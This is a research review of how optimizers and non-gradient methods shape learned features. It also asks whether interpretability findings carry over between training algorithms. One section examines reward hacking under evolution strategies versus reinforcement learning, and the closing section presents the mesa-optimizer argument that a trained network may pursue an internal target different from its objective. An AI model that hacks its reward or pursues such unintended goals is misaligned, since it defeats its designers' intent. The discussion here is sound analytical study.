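Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose and design optimizers both for their speed and for the solutions they produce. In one of their examples, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits two classes at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network was accurate only on the last pair when trained with Adam, but kept some of its ability on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference.

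This supports their claim that optimizers change solutions, but it also shows that the changes are hard to predict. Without its running averages, Shampoo takes the same step as Muon. Yet in their experiment with scrambled digits, Shampoo produced a lower effective rank than SGD or AdamW, while Muon produced a higher one in the larger networks. Pascanu and colleagues think a low rank helps because it leaves room for later tasks, but Ruan and colleagues think a high rank helps because it provides more features to reuse.

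A developer who wants to avoid a spurious feature would also need to know whether it is stronger or weaker than the right one. A developer who knows this can often change the data instead of the optimizer. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, retraining the last layer of the SGD-trained network on balanced data helped far more than switching to Adam.

Designing an optimizer to give the network a specific property is more promising. Pascanu and colleagues describe one that multiplies each weight's step by a power of its current size. If the power is 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and a developer can delete many of them after training with little loss of accuracy. Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting the model's weights in a different form could have the same effect. Changing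 the optimizer is easier when a developer is fine-tuning an existing model they cannot redesign.

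## Networks found by evolutionary search compared with gradient training

Evolutionary search makes random changes to a network and keeps or combines the changes that work well. Unlike SGD, Adam and Muon, it does not use a gradient. If the learning algorithm strongly affects which features a network learns, the effect should be easy to see when comparing these two approaches.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

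Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture one pixel at a time, computing the colour from the pixel's position and its distance from the centre. A user saw 15 pictures, picked one or more as parents, and received a new set drawn by mutated copies of the parents' networks. The site's algorithm, NEAT, started with small networks, changed their weights at random, and occasionally added a neuron or a connection. Users could also continue from pictures that others had published. They bred thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

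Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, trained new networks by gradient descent to draw the same three pictures, then compared them with the evolved networks. Networks like these are unusually easy to examine because plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel shows everything that neuron does.

Before training, the researchers had to convert the evolved networks into ordinary layers. NEAT produces irregular wiring, in which a connection may skip several layers, and gradient descent got stuck on the skull image in all three attempts with the original wiring. A connection from layer 2 to layer 7, for example, became a chain of neurons in layers 3 to 6 that copy the value unchanged, and missing connections became weights of zero. The converted network computes exactly what the evolved one did. For comparison, the researchers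 trained networks with the same layers for 100,000 steps, starting from random weights on every connection. They call this "conventional SGD", although each step used all the pixels rather than a random sample.

The two networks produce skull images that look identical, but their hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the hidden neurons show irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only at the output.

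Varying a single weight in the evolved skull network opens and closes the mouth, and varying one in the evolved apple network swings the stem. In the gradient-trained networks, changing a weight usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the evolved networks' features "unified factored" and those of the gradient-trained networks "fractured entangled". A representation is unified if the network computes a regularity once and reuses it, and factored if the network keeps independent aspects of the output separate. It is fractured if the network handles the same regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if changing one aspect disturbs another.

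*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) illustrates the first distinction with a network that computes the absolute value of x once and multiplies it by a weight k. Changing k changes the steepness equally on both sides of zero. A fractured network might have one weight for positive inputs and another for negative ones. With both weights at 1, it gives the same outputs as the first network with k = 1, but changing either weight alone breaks the symmetry.

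The gradient-trained network might contain tidy features spread across neurons, as in the earlier example of two networks whose activations differed by a rotation. Kumar and colleagues checked this by plotting the main directions of variation in each layer instead of single neurons. The patterns looked slightly more organized than those of single neurons, but nothing like the evolved network's. Changing the weights along random directions distorted the gradient-trained network's picture, while the evolved network's picture changed in meaningful ways.

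Most of this evidence is visual and comes from three pictures, but the contrast is large. It shows more vividly than RSA or CKA scores how differently two networks can compute the same outputs.

### What else differed

The comparison does not isolate the learning rule, because almost everything about the search differed:

| | Evolved network | Gradient-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Grew from a small network and stayed sparse | Fixed from the start, with every connection between neighbouring layers |
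| Target | None, and users could change direction at any time | The finished picture |
| How weights changed | Random mutation and recombination | The gradient of the pixel error |
| What counted as better | Whatever people liked | A smaller pixel error |

The way NEAT grows a network could by itself explain the symmetry. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembled a face. A neuron that NEAT adds after a symmetric neuron can easily be symmetric too, so later features built on the earlier symmetry. The gradient-trained network had all its neurons from the start and had to learn both halves of the skull at once.

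People tend to like symmetry, but they also choose among mutated copies, so a network whose mutations produce appealing variations will have more descendants than one whose mutations produce a mess. Picbreeder therefore indirectly selected for networks in which changing a weight has a sensible effect. The weight tests measure this property, and minimizing pixel error does not reward it.

The choice of pictures also favoured the evolved networks. Each target was a picture that a small evolved network had already produced, so a compact solution was certain to exist, which might not be true for an arbitrary photograph.

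An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley separates some of these factors by using NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, with no people involved. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. Size is only a rough sign of fractured features, but the result suggests that mutation and growth are not enough to prevent them. Kumar and colleagues think the open-ended search may matter more than the choice between NEAT and SGD.

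They say SGD doesn't necessarily produce fractured features, and they expect other methods, including evolutionary algorithms, to produce them too, especially when the search has a single fixed objective.

### Later tests of the Picbreeder result

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of wiring by keeping the evolved network's pattern of connections, randomizing the remaining weights and training them with Adam. With suitable settings, the hidden features became partly organized, and many were symmetric. The network could still represent the original solution, but gradient training never found it.

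They also started from a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining features became clearer and more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so the result depends on which connections remain. The best number of layers also differed from picture to picture.

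Their numerical score is the share of weights that can change slightly without making the picture unrecognizable, as judged by a vision-language model. It is a weak measure of organization because a network that was merely insensitive to its weights would also score well. The pictures of the hidden neurons are better evidence. When one network had to draw three pictures, the organized features disappeared, which is a reason for caution about larger networks that do many things.

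Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up by a group that includes two of the original researchers, changed the objective instead. They trained the butterfly network with Adam, but added a penalty from a second network. This second network compresses each hidden neuron's picture, which has 65,536 pixels, into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network's objective becomes

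pixel error + 0.1 × reconstruction error.

A symmetric or otherwise regular picture is easier to compress, so the penalty favours regular features. The butterfly network had the same disorganized features as before without the penalty, but successful runs with it produced many more symmetric features. The quality still varied with the random seed, and the network trained with the penalty drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

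The penalty also sped up grokking (delayed generalization) in a small Transformer learning division modulo 97. With ordinary weight decay, which keeps weights small, the network needed a median of 98,000 steps to solve new examples. The most effective version of the penalty reduced this to 8,000.

Both of these studies used backpropagation, yet the features became more regular when the wiring or the objective changed. Backpropagation therefore does not inevitably produce the disorganized skull. The studies do not show that the learning rule is irrelevant, however, because neither compared two rules under the same conditions. One could make that comparison by evolving only the weights of the fixed, dense network toward the finished skull. Training a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors in order would test whether the sequence of pictures matters.

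The difference can affect later learning, whatever its cause. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained the evolved and gradient-trained networks on one part of a picture, first toward a changed version and then back to the original. In one task, the skull's mouth gradually opened and closed. After each cycle, they measured the damage to the part of the picture left out of training.

Over 30 cycles, the evolved networks forgot less than the gradient-trained ones in all four tasks with changes that suited the evolved networks' features. The researchers had searched over depth, width, optimizer and activation function for the gradient-trained networks that forgot least. The evolved networks had no advantage when the new picture had an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, a change that badly damaged every network.

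The four suitable changes came from adjusting single weights in the evolved networks, which favours those networks. But the evolved skull network also forgot less when the targets were a different open mouth and a smaller nose produced by an image-editing model, though some other edited targets worked less well. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more. Compactness seems to help, but it can't be the only reason, because gradient-trained networks with the same architecture as the evolved ones forgot more than larger gradient-trained networks.

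### Evolution strategies for language models

Picbreeder relies on people choosing between images, which would not work for a large language model. Evolution strategies are more practical, and despite the name they have little in common with Picbreeder. They keep the architecture fixed, use a numerical reward instead of human choice, and maintain only one current network at a time.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights. At each step, the algorithm makes N copies of the model and adds random noise ε_n, multiplied by a noise scale σ, to the weights θ of each copy. It measures each copy's reward R_n, then updates the original:

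θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ_n Z_n ε_n,

where α is the step size and Z_n is the copy's reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The model moves toward the noise that did better than average and away from the noise that did worse. No backward pass is necessary.

The two-weight network with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4 shows how rough a single step can be. The reward is minus half the squared error, σ is 0.1 and α is 0.05. If the noise for two copies is (1, −1) and (−1, 2), their weights are (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and they predict 0.18 and 0.24. The second copy is closer to the target of 1, so its Z is 1 and the first copy's is −1. The update is 0.05 × (−1, 1.5), which changes the weights to (0.45, 0.475). The prediction improves from 0.2 to 0.214, even though the update lowers w₁ and backpropagation would raise it.

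With enough copies, such errors average out, and the expected update points approximately along the gradient of the average reward over nearby weight settings. In this sense, evolution strategies are a noisy form of gradient training on a slightly smoothed objective, so they differ much less from backpropagation than Picbreeder did.

Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per step. They compared evolution strategies with gradient-based reinforcement learning on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models. The largest gap was on a model with 3 billion weights, where evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5% and the best gradient-based result was 32.5%.

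### Evidence on reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Qiu and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning models to give concise answers. A reward for conciseness is easy to hack because a useless answer can be short. They report that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to hack the reward unless they added a further penalty, while models trained with evolution strategies behaved reasonably without one.

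Their explanation is that evolution strategies optimize a whole distribution of nearby models, which is harder to hack than a single model. Suppose the intended behaviour always earns a reward of 8 and a hack earns 10, but small random changes to the weights break the hack nine times out of ten, leaving a reward of 0. The hack then averages 1, so evolution strategies favour the intended behaviour. If the hack instead survives nine times out of ten, it averages 9, and evolution strategies favour the hack.

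The explanation therefore covers only fragile hacks. A habit of giving very short answers could well survive small changes to the weights, so something else may have contributed, perhaps that the model changed less. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, note that evolution strategies produced a much lower KL divergence in the conciseness experiment. KL divergence measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the original's.

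This is still some evidence that a training algorithm can affect whether a model does what its designers wanted. But it comes from only one simple reward, and an extra penalty could also restrain reinforcement learning, which suggests that the difference is not fundamental.

### Similar accuracy from very different weights

Hoy and colleagues made a closer comparison of evolutionary search with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that many developers use for reasoning models. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and uses backpropagation to make the better-than-average ones more likely. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on four tasks, using 200 training examples for each. The table gives test accuracy after training on one task at a time.

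| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

They then trained on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 steps of evolution strategies per task, and measured how far the weights had moved. After the first task, the distance from the original model was 87.3 for evolution strategies and 1.00 for GRPO. Over the whole sequence, the changes from evolution strategies were 87 to 107 times as large as those from GRPO. Evolution strategies also changed nearly every weight, while GRPO barely moved about 88% of them.

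The two weight changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. The researchers then mixed the two models' weights in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. The mixtures were about as accurate as the two trained models, or better, so no loss barrier (a region of worse models) separated the two. This is less surprising given that both models started from the same pretrained weights.

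**The random-walk account.** Hoy and colleagues explain all of this by noting that most changes to a large model's weights hardly affect performance on a given task. In such a direction, a copy's reward has nothing to do with its noise, so the update is just an average of N random numbers. These random steps accumulate. After T steps in a model with d weights, the expected squared distance is

α² × T × d / N.

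With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d = 4 billion, the formula predicts distances of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore a random walk, and a tiny part of it produced the improvement on the task. Nothing in GRPO drives movement in directions that do not affect the reward, so its change is much smaller. A random direction in so many dimensions is also almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

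The measured cosine similarity does not support the idea that evolution strategies find GRPO's solution and add harmless noise. Their change to the model was 87 times as long as GRPO's, so if it contained GRPO's whole change, the cosine similarity would be about 1/87, or 0.011. That is roughly a hundred times the measured value. Either the two methods improved the model in different ways, or only a small part of GRPO's own change was useful.

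**Effects on other tasks.** The noise also did some harm. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 percentage points with evolution strategies and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, the score had risen by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fallen by 1.3 with GRPO.

Evolution strategies also changed the model's outputs on tasks it wasn't being trained on more than GRPO did. On average, this drift was 53% as large as the drift on the trained task, compared with 23% for GRPO, but results varied so much among the three seeds that the size of the difference is uncertain. When the experiment was repeated with a Llama model and one seed, accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% to 20.3% during training on later tasks with evolution strategies, while it rose slightly with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues also cite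 Abdi and colleagues, who found substantial forgetting with evolution strategies in smaller models.

Factors other than the learning rule also contribute to these differences. GRPO used the AdamW optimizer and explored by sampling different words, while evolution strategies used plain steps and explored by changing the weights. Training length matters too, since 300 steps per task caused much more forgetting than 100.

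### Why distant weights can give similar features

Evolution strategies moved the model's weights a distance of 87, against 1 for GRPO, but this does not necessarily mean that they changed its features far more. Averaged over 4 billion weights, the typical change was about 0.0014 per weight for evolution strategies and 0.000016 for GRPO. If a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1, random changes of 0.001 to its weights mostly cancel and typically shift the total by 0.1. Changes a hundred times smaller, 0.00001 each, shift the total by the same amount if they all have the same sign.

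Reordering the hidden neurons also changes the weights but not the features, and networks with matching outputs can have different features, as the two skull networks did. Neither weight distance nor accuracy can therefore replace a direct comparison of activations.

Fine-tuning is also a limited test of what evolution strategies would learn by themselves. Backpropagation had already trained the original model on vast amounts of text, and both methods only adjusted the result. Many of the features in the two fine-tuned models probably date from that training. Training a language model from random weights with evolution strategies would be a stronger test, but the random walk would make it compute-intensive, since more copies would be needed to keep the noise down.

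The drift on other tasks shows that the two models behave differently, but it doesn't show that they have different goals, because a model can lose some general knowledge without pursuing a different outcome. An experimenter could look for a difference in behavioural goals by training both models to the same reward and then putting them in new situations where the intended behaviour and a hack would lead to different actions.

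## Whether interpretability findings carry over to other training algorithms

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside trained networks. Whether a finding from a network trained by backpropagation would also hold in one trained by another algorithm depends partly on the kind of finding.

### What has to match

Some findings concern a single coordinate of a network's activity, while others concern a direction, a weighted combination of coordinates. Researchers find directions with several tools. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the activity. A steering vector is a direction added to the activity to change the network's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into many directions, called features, with only a few active at once. Other findings describe which inputs a network treats as alike, or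 identify a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a step of the computation.

| The finding depends on | Example | What must be true of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Particular coordinates | Activation 138 is always large | The same coordinate has the same role |
| Directions | A probe detects negative sentiment | The same directions exist after one rotation of the whole space |
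| Similarity between inputs | A layer groups cats with dogs | The distances match, or at least the nearest neighbours |
| A causal circuit | One attention head counts open brackets | Some component does the same job, and removing it has the same effect |

If the distances between all inputs' activations were exactly the same in two networks, some rotation (perhaps with a reflection and a shift) would map one network's activations onto the other's, so directions would carry over for those inputs. Matching nearest neighbours is a much weaker condition. Even identical activations in one layer would not guarantee matching circuits, because two networks can compute the same activations in different ways.

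*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that a claim of convergence must specify what is being compared and which differences count as irrelevant before anyone can assess it. The same applies to a claim that a finding transfers between learning rules.

### Special coordinates in the residual stream

The clearest case in which the training algorithm determines an interpretability finding is the residual stream of a Transformer. The stream is a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Layers do this only through weight matrices, so someone could rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it, and get a network with exactly the same outputs but different coordinates.

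The network's function does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so we would not expect any coordinate to be special. A strong feature should point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of size 100 would typically contribute only about 100/√1,280, or 2.8, to each.

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large Transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value.

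The researchers also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. For example, 99 values of about ±1 and one value of 20 have a kurtosis above 60. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates would follow a bell curve. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activations. The model therefore had a privileged basis, in which individual coordinates carry special meaning.

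Layer normalization was the first suspected cause of the extreme values, because it treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions when it rescales the residual stream before each layer. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that works identically in any rotated coordinate system, but the extreme values remained and, if anything, became more extreme.

The second was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help a network to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model barely changed its loss. The researchers also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream, and both learned as well as the original:

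- When every layer used the same rotation, the stream itself had a kurtosis of about 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations.
- When each read and write had its own rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared everywhere.

The special coordinates were therefore not needed for good performance, and they appeared only when many layers shared the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused them, since it was the strongest remaining influence that treats coordinates differently from other directions, but they did not test another optimizer.

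A later replication compared Adam with SGD with momentum, using a model with 12 million weights that learned to write simple children's stories. With Adam, the model's kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the value for a bell curve. With SGD, it stayed near that value throughout training. The SGD run reached the same loss, though it took about 16 times as many steps, so the difference was not due to SGD having learned less. This is strong evidence that the optimizer caused the effect in that model, although the model was tiny.

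### How Adam makes coordinates matter

Rotating the coordinates used to describe a network's weights changes Adam's path but not SGD's. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). SGD moves along the gradient, at 18 degrees to the first axis. Adam's first step keeps only the signs, so it moves along (1, 1), at 45 degrees. If the coordinates are rotated so that the first axis lies along the gradient, SGD makes the same move as before, but Adam now moves along the gradient too.

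In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) worked out which optimizers train differently depending on the basis used for the weights. Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor do, but SGD, Muon, Shampoo and a modified Adam with one shared scale for all the weights do not. Singh then tested the theory on attention heads, where rotating the query and key weights together leaves the output unchanged. Pairs of small Transformers started with the same function but differently rotated heads, and saw the same data in the same order. Pairs trained with SGD continued to match except for rounding errors. Pairs trained with Adam diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights, which are unaffected by the rotation, differed by 56%.

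This explains how Adam can make coordinates special, but not why a few become huge. In the example above, Adam actually spread its step more evenly over the two coordinates than SGD did. Part of the answer may come from an identity in He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. For activity of a fixed average size, it says that

concentration in a few neurons + squared correlations between neurons = squared similarity between inputs,

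leaving out constants. Suppose a layer gives nearly the same activity for every input, as deep Transformers tend to do. The right-hand side is then large, so at least one term on the left must be large too. With two neurons, the shared activity could be (1, 1), which makes the neurons perfectly correlated, or (1.41, 0), which puts everything in one neuron. The identity permits both. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam is bad at creating correlations between coordinates because it scales each one separately, so the activity ends up concentrated. That is plausible, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of the argument is not fully rigorous.

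Their experiments show that Adam is not the only cause. They trained language models with 125 million weights using either AdamW or SOAP, an optimizer that applies AdamW in rotated coordinates chosen during training. They also compared three Transformer layer designs, including their own "Outlier Protected" design, which removes the usual normalization. The table gives their version of kurtosis, which is 1 when all neurons are equally active.

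| Layer design | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Changing either the optimizer or the architecture greatly reduced the outliers. In larger models (7 billion weights) trained with AdamW, the standard design reached a kurtosis of more than 600, while the Outlier Protected design stayed below 10 with the same loss. Smaller learning rates also reduced the outliers.

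The claim that some residual stream coordinates are special applies to a particular combination of optimizer and architecture. It might not hold for language models trained with Muon. However, Adam usually still trains the embedding and unembedding layers of these models, at either end of the residual stream, and this could make some coordinates special.

Each hidden neuron inside a layer applies a non-linear function to the weighted sum of its inputs, so rotating the neurons' coordinates would change what the network computes. This makes those coordinates special under any training algorithm, though the algorithm and the random seed still affect which neuron does what.

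### A sparse autoencoder on a second seed

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which measures how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions to reconstruct the original activity. Suppose the feature for "dog" points along (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in another. An encoder made for the first network would measure "dog" along the wrong direction in the second.

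In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), this happened between networks that differed only in their random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one of nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and applied it to the others. McCann then found the single rotation that best matched each copy's activations to the first copy's, and applied the autoencoder again with that rotation. A reconstruction score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is equivalent to always guessing the average activity. The ranges in the table cover different layers.

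| Activations from other seeds | Reconstruction score | Correlation of each feature's activity with the first copy |
|---|---|---|
| As they are | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| After rotation | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Without the rotation, the autoencoder was usually worse than useless. The coordinates changed a lot even within a single training run. An autoencoder transferred between an early and a late version of the same model scored −0.86 without rotation and 0.73 with it.

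McCann concludes that the features are the same except for a rotation. The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. In a much smaller model that processed brackets, random noise with the same average and correlations as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, while the rotated activations of other seeds scored 0.98 to 0.99. A high score therefore mainly shows that the activations have the same overall shape. The last column is more informative about individual features. Depending on the layer, only 15% to 51% of the features in Pythia had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation, so many did not clearly carry over even to another seed.

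McCann also found that when each copy had its own sparse autoencoder, about 98% of the decoder directions had a close counterpart in another copy without any rotation. This is puzzling because McCann reports that the rotations between copies were indistinguishable from random ones, and a random rotation should have moved the decoder directions as well. In 512 dimensions, the best match among a few thousand unrelated directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, but the average best match was above 0.9. Possibly the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their directions hardly moved during training. In any case, the match between decoder directions is not good evidence of shared features.

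Random rotations also seem to conflict with the special coordinates that Adam creates, which should at least partly line up between seeds. The conflict may be small, because a few special coordinates would barely affect an average over all 512.

Steering vectors from the first Pythia copy also had the wrong effects on other copies. In a blog post on the results, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first should help, but does not report this as a finding.

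Circuits transferred less well than reconstruction did. McCann trained five copies of the bracket model that shared the same input and output weights and behaved almost identically. After matching their attention heads and neurons as closely as possible, McCann used the effect of removing each component from the first copy to predict the effect of removing its counterpart from another. The predicted and actual effects had correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69. The correlations could be this low even if the copies used the same algorithm. For example, if one copy counts brackets with a single head and another splits the counting between two, removing one head would do less damage in the second.

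### Baselines for a new learning rule

A sparse autoencoder trained on one backpropagation network can score −1 on another, so the same score on a predictive coding network does not prove that predictive coding learns different features. A rotation may raise the score to 0.9, but noise can score that high too, so this would not prove that the features are the same.

A fair test would fit the rotations on one set of inputs, compare the activity of individual features on another, and check whether networks trained with different rules agree less than networks trained with the same rule from different random seeds.

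Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that two standard sparse autoencoders trained on the same network sometimes share as little as 30% of their features. A type that allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once was more consistent, with an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features. A researcher who trains a new autoencoder for each learning rule therefore also needs to know how much two autoencoders for the same network differ, because some of the differences between learning rules may come from the autoencoders.

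### Do all good networks converge?

If all capable networks ended up with the same representations, the learning rule might not matter much. The Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that networks with different architectures, data and objectives converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as already overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

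Much of the original evidence came from comparing nearest neighbours. Researchers give images to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each image-caption pair, they find the closest other pairs in each model and count how many the two models share. Larger language models share more neighbours with vision models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared similarity scores between models' representations with scores from randomly paired inputs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction, CKA and other global measures largely stopped increasing with model size, but nearest-neighbour overlap still increased. The models' representations seemed to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

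Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction itself could remove the trend. The correction used the highest CKA score over all pairs of layers, and the score expected by chance can also rise with model size. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

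The measured overlap also depends heavily on the number of test items. When Shi and colleagues increased that number from 256 to 16,384, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that vision and language models had in common fell from 9.1% to 0.85%. Both figures were above chance, which would give about 3.9% and 0.06%, but the agreement was coarse. With more items, the ten nearest are much closer together, so the models have to match on finer distinctions. The overlap between different seeds of one language model hardly changed. The same test could show whether networks trained with two different learning rules agree as closely as two seeds or only as coarsely as vision and language models.

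Some of the similarity between trained networks' representations may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. But training might have replaced one shared pattern with another, so most of the similarity between the trained models could still be learned.

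These tests compared models with different sizes, data, objectives and architectures, but none varied the learning rule, since all the models were trained with gradients. Similarly, Simon and colleagues list shared representations among the universal phenomena of deep learning, but they define a learning rule as a gradient-based update.

Shi and colleagues varied other parts of the training procedure and found that they affected how well two networks' representations agreed. They trained pairs of linear networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs. With plain gradient descent from ordinary starting weights, none of the 48 pairs at any finite dataset size met their standards for matching distances, CKA or nearest neighbours. With weight decay or very small starting weights, the pairs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 training examples. This fits Braun and colleagues' result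 on small weights.

Image classifiers were less sensitive to weight decay. All 96 pairs of classifiers trained on 250,000 images without it still agreed on nearest neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that such agreement would be unreliable. A learning rule could therefore change the exact distances between inputs while leaving their nearest neighbours much the same, but testing this would require varying the rule.

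### Tools applied to networks trained without backpropagation

Published studies that apply sparse autoencoders to networks trained without backpropagation are hard to find. The terms can be confusing, because some Hebbian and predictive coding networks, such as those surveyed in *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), learn sparse codes themselves. These networks use sparse coding to represent their input, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a tool for examining features that a network has already learned.

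Some of the simpler tools have produced results on networks trained with other algorithms. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón's classification layer, for example, served as a probe of their frozen Hebbian features. Its accuracy shows that class information was easy to read from those features, but not that a probe from a backpropagation network would work on them. Lance and Kieu's search for influential channels is closer to circuit analysis, although it did not establish how those channels worked together. Kumar and colleagues examined individual neurons in the Picbreeder networks, but those networks were tiny and differed from the gradient-trained ones in more than the learning rule.

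Fine-tuning offers an easier first test in large language models. McCann cites Kissane and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders usually transfer from a base model to its chat version, presumably because fine-tuning leaves most of the coordinates in place. Hoy and colleagues fine-tuned models from the same base with either evolution strategies or GRPO, so those models would also share most of their coordinates. A researcher could apply the base model's autoencoder to both and see which features changed. This could show whether the two methods adjust existing features differently, but not which features evolution strategies would produce from random weights.

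## Arguments about how training algorithms select goals

Researchers can examine a network's features directly, but most claims about how training selects goals rest on argument. The best-known arguments usually treat training as a single process. To judge whether a different learning rule would change their conclusions, we need to separate the rule from the objective, the data and the way the network plans.

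### Networks that learn to search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that runs its own search. Such a network, which they call a mesa-optimizer, considers possible actions or plans and picks the ones that score best on an internal target. Its search would emerge from training, unlike the search through possible moves that programmers build into chess programs.

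Their first premise is that search pays off when tasks are varied. They measure selection in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate behaviours. Suppose training can supply P bits spread over N tasks, and a search procedure that adds x bits on every task costs f(x) bits to build. Each task then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P is 1,000 bits and a search that adds 10 bits to each task uses up 200 of them, then with 10 tasks, each task gets 100 bits without the search and 90 with it. With 100 tasks, each gets 10 bits without it and 18 with it. A bias toward simple solutions could also favour search, because a program that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.

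But training also has to be able to reach the search procedure. Gradient descent and genetic algorithms both improve a network in small steps, and a partly formed search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat whether training can reach one as an open question.

The next premise is that the internal target may differ from the training objective, because training mostly rewards a network for what it does, not why it does it. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. An agent that searches for doors and one that searches for red things would earn the same reward. Their behavior would differ only in a maze with a blue door and a red object.

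Biases in training could then decide between the two targets. Many unintended targets fit the training data, so some are probably simpler than the intended one, and a bias toward simplicity would favour them. A bias toward fast computation would discourage search, but if search appeared anyway, the bias would favour substitutes for the objective that are faster to evaluate. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who cares only about spreading genes. That child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain would know immediately to avoid it.

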